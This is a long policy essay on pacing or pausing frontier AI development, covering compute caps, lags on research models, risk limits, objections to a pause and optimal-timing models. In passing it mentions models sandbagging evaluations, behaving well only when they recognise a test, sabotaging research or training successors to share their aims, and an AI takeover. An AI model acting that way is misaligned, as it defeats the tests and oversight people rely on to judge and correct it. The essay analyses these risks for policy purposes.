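In the AI Futures Project's modelling, these floors add most of their delay at relatively low levels of capability, which the group considers the wrong place for it. For example, if an early stage of progress would take 12 months and a later one only two, a rule that made progress three times slower would add 24 months to the early stage and four to the later one.

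In a November version of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay the runaway phase of self-improvement by a year. They say this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. Companies would begin by logging every job on their chips and publishing how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example, 64% of computing power goes to capability research, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters.

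It is unclear whether the compute for extra safety research should come from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan tested taking it from customers instead. In his model, this cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also slowed capability research. A regulator who believed this result would hesitate to reserve 70% of compute for customers.

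**A lag on the models used for research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This works like Amodei's waiting period but lasts three to four and a half times as long. Compared with the floors, it allows faster progress when AI capabilities are low and slower progress when they are high, because using an older model slows research very little while AI adds little to it, but much more when each generation speeds up the work dramatically.

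The lag would also give outsiders time to notice problems, since the public would probably get new models before developers used them for research. It would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the group expects that to take some trial and error. elifland and romeo (2026) later compared the lag with caps on computing power in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, and rated the caps as similarly good or slightly better. They would ideally have both, since the cap slows progress immediately and the lag does more over the long term.

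Under a limit on risk, outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and companies would have to keep it below about 1% a month. In theory, this would provide extra time when people need it most. Companies could move quickly while they had good evidence of safety, but would have to slow down, or take a misbehaving model out of use, when the danger rose.

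The 1% figure comes from an illustration, not a measurement. The AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the rule could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%, close to that 40%. But the rule is meant to lengthen this period, and over 30 months the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of around 0.6%.

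The group admits that even a 1% risk is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour.

In August the group called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but said it needs more preparation and is harder to run well. By November one of its writers was arguing against relying on this kind of rule for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

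He also points out that an undeployed AI model can do harm if a spy steals it or the recipe for making it. As a stopgap, he would accept a six-month lag, a strict limit on computing power for AI research, or both. These rules are cruder than a risk limit, but an auditor can check a training date or a share of computing power without having to determine how dangerous the model is.

On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and companies could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, so each would work rather like a conditional pause. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build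 superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that using perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

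### Whether to stop now or later

If companies or governments can manage only a short pause, they must choose when to use it. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause", timed to do the most good. Ideally, models would by then be advanced enough to teach researchers something about the dangerous systems to come, but not yet dangerous themselves. A six-month pause in 2023 would have given researchers six months to study GPT-4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (reported in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*), which means saving most of the waiting for just before launch.

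Nobody knows in advance when that moment will come, so some proposals would base the timing on test results. Regulators would agree on standard tests and a risk limit, with some margin for error, and require companies to stop improving any system that reached the limit. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what they would do if it did.

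The tests have to work, though, and companies have to want to run them. A company that would lose months of progress by failing has a reason to make its model underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating. Westover raises a problem that is harder to fix, which is that if bad behaviour in a test can stop development, companies have less reason to run the tests most likely to provoke it. The public may then know less about what models can do. The Hugging Face break-in came to light because OpenAI was running that sort of test.

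Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research group Forethought, argues that the political will to pause is limited and should be saved for later, when a pause would do the most good. Voters and investors may put up with one costly halt but not three. On this view, if a government stops development in 2027 without dramatic results, it may have no support for another halt in 2029, when models are much more dangerous and could do much of the safety research themselves.

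Wei Dai replies that an early pause makes later ones more likely, because only the first has to overcome the objection that nobody has ever done this. The first pause also leaves behind experienced auditors and companies that have already planned for a stop. The AI Futures Project lists the precedent and practical experience among the advantages of pacing early. It adds that people who plan to wait may never act. The government may change its mind, or AI may have passed a more dangerous level by the time everyone accepts that it has reached the agreed one.

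Davidson treats the will to pause as something people use up, while Dai treats it as something that grows with practice. Both can happen, just as a fire drill makes the next evacuation faster but repeated false alarms lead people to stay at their desks. An early pause is more likely to be remembered as useful practice if it produces visible results, such as better security or a working system of audits.

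The halts of 2026 give Dai some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training more than once within a few months. But these halts lasted weeks, and most followed an embarrassing failure, so they are weak evidence of whether a country would accept a second stop of six months or a year.

Waiting has practical risks too. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may not work as well as the driver hopes. If the pause comes as a surprise, governments may have too little time to negotiate with each other.

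In August the AI Futures Project was confident that strong measures would be worthwhile from roughly the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether strong measures were already worthwhile. By the end of November, Westover said there was an urgent need to slow down, and Lifland wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible. The year's break-ins and security failures had persuaded Westover that developing AI at full speed was unsafe.

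A lag on research models avoids some of this dispute because governments could require it early, but most of its effect would come later. If Davidson is right, it would use up little political will at first, since nine-month-old models would still be nearly as useful as new ones. If Dai is right, auditors and companies could practice before the dangerous period began. Even people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have little reason to oppose the lag, because if they are right, it would hinder companies very little.

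## The case against a pause

Some opponents of a pause, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI will suddenly transform the world by improving itself. They think society has more time than AI companies believe, and better ways to protect itself than holding back the technology. Other opponents accept that the danger may be near but argue that a pause would prolong it, that governments might never allow development to restart, or that the wrong people would take charge.

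### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. Both changed the world slowly, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and customers have to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. A company might train a better medical model in months, but a hospital could need years to change how its doctors work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, with people staying in control throughout. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

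If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would, in their words, "make things much worse". They would rather build resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", according to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Resilience to AI-assisted hacking might mean patching software faster, keeping offline backups and practising recovery. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands) brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and its protection is gone once someone steals the model or builds another. Resilience spreads the defences across society. They admit that governments have been reluctant to fund it, partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier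 to justify than changing society at large.

Some opponents of a pause object to basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of thousands of fires, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. This is a fair criticism of Scher and colleagues, who think a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. But without such records, nobody can show that the risk is small enough to ignore either.

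In more recent writing, they take rapid progress more seriously. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct unless there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, since many pause advocates fear exactly this. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and that resilience "must become central". They are now testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, where no computer can check the answer. The first results suggest that agents cannot do this yet, since expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

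The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built fit this pattern, because they succeeded at problems with public tests. But much of the work of improving a model is also measured by a score, and a company doesn't need publishable papers to do that work faster. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much it would accelerate capabilities or how dangerous it would be, but they recommend preparing for it now.

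Slow adoption may also protect people less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI delays the benefits but does not prevent damage from a company's internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, one critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but worries that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

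Resilience also requires that people remain able to recover. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes this point against those who reject all restraint. He argues that if they admit survival might depend on slowing down in some realistic scenarios, their "plan is to die" in those scenarios (Carlsmith, 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). He wants governments at least to build the capacity to slow development if the evidence becomes more worrying.

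Slowing AI progress and patching the world's software can work together, because patching takes time. Kapoor and his co-authors accept that slowing change can provide "valuable time", but they object to treating it as the main defence.

### Longer exposure to danger

Someone convinced of the danger may still want to get through it quickly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) first assume that the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology (a pure state hazard). The cumulative risk at each level is then that yearly chance multiplied by the time the world spends there. Faster progress shortens the time at every level and so lowers the total risk, even if the next level is more dangerous, because the world would have to pass through it anyway.

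The argument works only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. A permanent halt would not help in this model, because even a small constant risk becomes a near-certainty over enough time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so the yearly risk could rise at first and later fall, and growth would make the safer period arrive sooner.

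For example, suppose the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until superintelligence arrives in 20 years and makes it safe:

- Without a pause, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.
- With a ten-year pause, it is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

If the danger comes from launching superintelligence, and the launch carries a 10% risk whenever it happens, a temporary pause does not change the risk. This kind of danger is a step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same result for what economists call the Russian roulette model, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger. Developing the technologies sooner leaves the total risk the same, and only giving up the later ones reduces it.

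A pause becomes worthwhile when people learn something during it. The table adds one case in which safety research cuts the launch risk by a fifth each year, and another in which the world also faces a 1% yearly risk during the pause. In the last three rows, superintelligence is ready to launch when the pause begins.

| Kind of danger | No pause | Five-year pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
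| 1% a year, with superintelligence 20 years away | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| 10% at launch, whatever the date | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% at launch, falling by a fifth each year | 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| The same falling launch risk, plus 1% a year while waiting | 10% | 8.0% | 10.5% |

In the last row, a five-year pause makes the world safer than no pause, but a ten-year pause leaves it slightly worse off. The second five years cut the launch risk by only about two percentage points but add almost five points of other risk.

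Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their result to cases where all technologies speed up or slow down together, but a pause on frontier AI would slow only one. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard in year t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², which shrinks at the same rate however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

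A pause therefore looks much better if readiness depends mainly on time than if it depends on technological progress. Setting up treaties, regulators and audits mostly takes time, but alignment research may need stronger models to study, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

### Whether a pause would ever end

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave a personal estimate of a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, under legal restrictions with no fixed end date. He saw three ways this could happen: governments could ban advanced AI outright, keep extending a temporary pause (as Germany did after suspending nuclear power for three months in 2011), or set safety rules so strict that no developer could meet them.

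Barnett thought officials would naturally extend a pause. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, so they would always have a reason to wait a little longer. Enforcement would also get harder as chips and algorithms improved, because people could train dangerous models on ever smaller computers. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He was much less certain that a brief pause would do harm.

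A newer version of the argument concerns investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress to a huge rise in funding, which depends on market sentiment. If a pause interrupted that funding, investors might not return for a long time, and progress would depend on slow improvements in chips. wolajacy argues that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

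Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also asks why today's society should sacrifice so much to keep later generations from making the decision, as if they were less able to make it.

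Barnett and Grace disagree less than they seem to. He counts restrictions as indefinite if they have no end date and delay AI by more than ten years, while she is talking about an extremely long time. A 20-year pause could therefore confirm his warning without refuting her. How bad such a pause would be depends partly on how much weight people give to those who would die waiting for AI's medical benefits.

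Companies would probably lobby to end a pause, since they would have the motive and could keep earning money from existing models. Those sales would also soften the collapse in investment that wolajacy expects. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) argues that people are only beginning to put today's models to use, and that specialised AI could save lives without superintelligence. Barnett's warning is most convincing against a pause that ends only when someone proves AI safe. Officials would have less excuse to extend a pause if the law set a condition for ending it that developers could realistically meet.

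### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom favours a short wait just before launch, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm.

Several arguments against a pause concern public opinion. Like Davidson, Bostrom worries that pausing too early could reduce support for a later pause. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them may lose credibility. A bitter campaign could also produce extremists on one side and unite AI companies on the other, making careful safety policy harder to achieve.

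A pause could also drive developers underground or to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could push AI towards military uses and secrecy. Some countries might cheat on an international agreement, or accuse others of cheating until the dispute became a conflict. A government given enough power to prevent all this might use that power for other purposes. An economic slump during a pause could make people more hostile to each other, and criminals would still have access to existing AI models.

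Pause advocates reply that much of this describes a failed pause, because research that continues in secret or abroad hasn't been stopped. They add that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without creating a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to find than either. PauseAI expects that tracking chip sales would reveal most secret projects. It thinks criminals and other private groups would need at least a decade longer than the big companies to build human-level AI in secret.

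People have to judge a policy by the version governments are likely to adopt, and PauseAI admits that politics may produce a compromise worse than no pause, such as an international pause with poor enforcement. Its remedy is to explain consistently what it wants, which seems weak protection. Carlsmith adds that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the length of his list is weak evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that such leads are currently only a few months.

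### Stored-up chips and algorithms

Bostrom lists overhang among the risks of a pause. Gains in chips and algorithms build up during the pause, and developers can use them all at once when it ends. Society would then face a much stronger AI without having had time to adapt to weaker versions. In the worst case, the pause lasts until people can run a dangerous model on a home computer, where no government can control it.

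The gap could grow quickly. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as in Belrose's calculation, it rises fourfold in five years. If better algorithms also keep cutting the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, that number falls by a factor of 243 over the same period. Together, these trends would make a dollar of training go about twice as far after six months and almost 1,000 times as far after five years.

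Developers would have made these gains without a pause too, so a pause does not make AI more capable on a given date than it would otherwise have been. The danger is that one large jump replaces many small steps, each of which would have given people a chance to find problems. Governments could reduce that danger by lifting the limit gradually. If they let companies triple their effective training effort every six months, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take a little over three years, and longer if chips and algorithms kept improving.

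The other remedy is to pause chip and algorithm research as well, which PauseAI supports. This makes the jump smaller but requires more surveillance, so it strengthens Barnett's objection. The overhang objection is also in some tension with wolajacy's prediction of an AI winter. If investors lost interest during a pause, companies would buy fewer chips, and fewer would be available when the pause ended.

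### Who would be in charge

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who still advises him, thinks the companies are asking for the wrong thing. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September that he asked why they need the government's permission to slow down. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of a system of official approval. Axios reported that after Amodei outlined legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", a term for an industry gaining control of the rules that should restrain it.

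The charge has some economic logic. OpenAI can pay for audits and evaluators, and wait months for approval, more easily than a small competitor can. If a new company needs official approval before it can release a strong model, the existing leaders face less competition. They probably know the officials who write the rules, too.

This argument applies more to licences and audits than to a full stop at the frontier. A stop would hurt the leading companies most, because smaller companies could catch up during it. Legislators could also limit the advantage by applying the rules only to companies that use very large amounts of computing power.

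Sacks is right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026. It can't make its rivals slow down too, which is why the companies want common rules. Liability would help with ordinary harms, and Constantin notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on December 9. But no company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and after an irreversible one there might be no courts left to enforce liability.

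Sacks also doubts that the danger is serious. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new push for AI reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether the models are dangerous.

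Dave Karpf starts from a similar distrust of the companies and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei probably believes what he writes. But Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks the company's proposals all happen to serve its own interests. He objects most to Amodei's September plan to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose severe fines.

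Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from the same investors, they are hardly independent, and if they earn a fifth of it, they may soon apply for a job at the company they are supposed to check. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001.

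Amodei's proposal in his November essay to put the evaluators into law answers part of this. It would still matter who paid them and whether they could force a company to stop. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Timothy Noah takes a similar position to Karpf, calling for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design.

Carlsmith worries that many kinds of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. An international body that approved new models might need to see each country's secret algorithms, which governments would be reluctant to share.

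### Which pauses the objections apply to

Two of the objections apply to a pause of any length or design. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects of AI will spread slowly and people will stay in control, even a six-month pause has drawbacks and prevents little harm. And if most of the danger is a state hazard, every month of waiting adds to the danger, though the increase can be small. In the 20-year example above, a six-month pause would raise the total risk from about 18.2% to 18.6%.

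Barnett's warning about a police state and the concern about a 1,000-fold overhang are objections to long pauses. Both are much weaker against a six-month pause, provided it ends on time. The fear of handing the lead to an authoritarian country applies mainly to national pauses, or to international ones that nobody can verify.

A well-drafted law could avoid regulatory capture, military exemptions and evaluators without legal powers, although the companies with the most to lose would lobby over the drafting. Bostrom suggests that a limited agreement might avoid some of the dangers he lists. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

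## How the best length can be calculated

Delaying superintelligence can make its launch safer, but other dangers build up in the meantime. Anyone who puts numbers on both effects can calculate how long to wait. The calculation is simple, and people disagree mainly about which numbers to use and whose deaths should count.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that everyone alive has a yearly chance *m* of dying from something other than superintelligence. Launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *P*. If the launch succeeds, everyone still alive gains something of great value, such as centuries of healthy life. While people wait, safety research reduces *P* at a rate *r*.

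Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a successful launch at the rate *rP*. But some people die before the launch and miss its benefits. They would have received those benefits only with probability 1 − *P*, so this cost builds up at the rate *m*(1 − *P*). It makes sense to keep waiting as long as

*rP* > *m*(1 − *P*)

and to launch once the two sides are equal, which happens when

*P* = *m* / (*r* + *m*).

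Calculus gives the same answer. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch after *t* years is e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*), which peaks when *P* has fallen to *m*/(*r* + *m*). The formula ignores the value of the years people live before the launch, but that value is small compared with the value of centuries of extra life.

For example, the average person alive has about 40 years left, so let *m* be 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and let *P* start at 50%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 (the continuous rate equivalent to a 10% cut over a year). At first, waiting lowers the launch risk by about 5.3 percentage points a year, while the loss from waiting is only 1.25 points a year. The benefit then shrinks because there is less risk left to remove, and the loss grows because a launch has become more likely to succeed. The two are equal after about nine years, when the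 launch risk is about 19%. If research instead halves the risk every year, *r* is about 0.69, and the best time to launch is after about 3.8 years, when the risk is about 3.5%.

The table shows what happens to people who launch earlier or later than that.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk, falling 10% a year | Chance of living to see a safe launch | Launch risk, halving every year | Chance of living to see a safe launch |
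|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 61% | 3.1% | 88% |
| 9 | 19% | 64% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 15 | 10% | 62% | almost 0 | 69% |
| 30 | 2% | 46% | almost 0 | 47% |

When safety research is slow, getting the length of a pause wrong by several years matters little to the average person. Waiting 15 years instead of nine lowers their chance of seeing a safe launch by less than three percentage points but nearly halves the risk that everyone dies. So anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival, beyond their own, has reason to wait considerably longer than the formula's result.

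Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* credits a minimalist version of this model to Binder (2021), who weighed the state hazard of a delay against the step hazard of the launch. In Binder's version, the best time to launch is when the percentage growth rate of the chance of success equals the rate at which the background hazard kills people. This is equivalent to the condition above. The model includes no rivals who could launch first.

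### What a longer life is worth

Bostrom applies this reasoning to people who are alive today. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if (1 − *P*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *P* is the probability that the launch kills everyone and 40 is the average number of years people have left without superintelligence. People could therefore accept any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

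The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never launching. Once people can wait, how good life would be after a successful launch hardly affects the calculation, because the same benefit is at stake in both a delay and a failed launch. In an appendix, Bostrom shows that if risk falls by 10% a year, nobody in this model should launch at a risk much above 19%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good.

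His full formula also counts the years before the launch, which lengthens the two waits in the example slightly, to 9.4 and 3.9 years. The next table gives more of his results. The columns marked 3% use a discount rate, meaning that people value each year of life 3% less than the year before.

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 20%, no discounting | Start at 20%, discounting at 3% | Start at 50%, no discounting | Start at 50%, discounting at 3% |
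|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait can be short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 90% a year, it reaches 2% within a year, and further waiting can reduce it only slightly. If it falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers launch risk by about 0.2 percentage points, while deaths during that year amount to about two points, so it makes sense to launch immediately. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, when research reduces the risk fast enough to justify waiting but too slowly to make it low soon.

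Slow progress has the opposite effect in the last column because discounting makes distant years of life count for less. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. Success then multiplies the value of a life by less than two, instead of by 35, and the highest risk that people should accept falls from 97% to about 44%. A launch with a 50% risk is worse than no launch, so people have to wait until the risk drops below the limit. If it fell by only 0.1% a year, they would wait 142 years. A large part of the case for launching early therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-fourth century as much as next year.

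Bostrom then makes the model more cautious. He keeps the 3% discount rate, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and gives people a moderate dislike of gambling with their lives. If safety improves by 10% a year, they launch at a risk of about 21% whether the risk started at 50%, 80% or 99%, but they wait longer when it started higher (8.4, 12.5 and 14.4 years). If safety improves by 50% a year, they launch at about 4%. The risk at launch therefore depends far more on the speed of safety research than on the starting risk.

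### A pause just before launch

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again after they have solved the easiest problems.

He divides the time after that point into four stages. For each stage, the table adds the launch risk at which people should stop waiting under the simple stopping rule, with *m* still at 2.5%.

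| Stage once the system exists | Yearly fall in risk | Keep waiting while risk is above | Risk at the end, if it began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 2% | 35% |
| The next year | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| The next five years | 5% | 33% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | 55% | |

If the starting risk is 50%, waiting through the first two stages is clearly worthwhile. After 1.3 years the risk has fallen to 26% and research slows down, so waiting longer would be expected to lose more lives than it saves. Bostrom's fuller model also gives 1.3 years as the best pause for a 50% starting risk, and the same for 20%. The best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. If the system is still five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause for a 20% starting risk is about nine months.

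These answers look more precise than they are. They are often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom's stages end at those times. He chose the stages to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured how long such a burst of progress would last. If it lasted three years, the best pause would often be about three years. The model does support the more general advice to wait while research is going unusually well and consider launching when it slows down.

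The same reasoning can favour building the system sooner. When Bostrom lets people choose how fast to proceed in the five-year case, with a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to skip the five years and launch 1.3 years from now. This assumes that researchers could do most of what five years of preparation would achieve more quickly once the system exists. It also assumes that people can keep the finished system safely under control while they study it, which the Hugging Face break-in makes doubtful. Pausing before the system is built would avoid that hazard.

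In Bostrom's calculations, if the background hazard doubles to 5% a year once the system exists, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% falls from 1.3 years to between six and seven months. If a medical breakthrough cut deaths before the launch to the level he expects afterwards, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years if people discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

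People could also decide the length of a pause as they go. In another version of the calculation, nobody knows the starting risk, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. People are better off with testing in both scenarios, because they launch sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly. This favours a conditional pause over a fixed one, as long as the tests work. They would fail to detect a dangerous system that behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested.

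### How many people die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age. That is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of a world population of about eight billion. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, a six-month pause would lead to about 31 million avoidable deaths. The true number would be lower, because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors even if a superintelligence invents them immediately.

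A launch that kills everyone would end eight billion lives, so each percentage point of launch risk means 80 million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay therefore saves at least as many lives as it loses if it lowers the launch risk by about 0.8 percentage points. A six-month pause needs to lower it by half as much. Such reductions would be easy to achieve if the risk is anywhere near the levels that many pause advocates fear, but hard if it is already below 1%.

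Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but the real rate is 0.8%. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and that a child and a 90-year-old are equally likely to die next year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay by about a factor of three. Setting *m* to 0.8% lengthens the best wait in the first example, where risk falls by 10% a year, from nine years to between 18 and 19, and lowers the risk at launch to 7%. The death rate of today's population would rise as people aged, so the best wait for them is somewhere between these two results.

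An average also hides a conflict between generations. In the same example, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch after about three months, at a risk of almost 49%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, since the old and the ill have the least time and the poor have less to lose. He also points out that the people who control the launch may never be very old or very sick, in which case each new group of leaders would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

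### Growth against extinction

In Bostrom's model, people gain more years of life. The economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk people should accept for more income. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant 1% yearly risk of extinction, and he calculates how long people should keep using it.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. For each year that people use the AI, a 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. The extra growth is worth 10% of consumption, so they should continue using it. But as people grow richer, they value each year of life more and extra income less. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

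When that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra money. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one in three risk of extinction along the way. If satisfaction has an upper limit, as in many standard economic models, they should stop much sooner. In Jones's main example of this kind, they use the AI for 4.5 years, become 57% richer and accept a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should stop immediately in every case, because the loss from the danger is 12% and the gain from growth is still only 10%.

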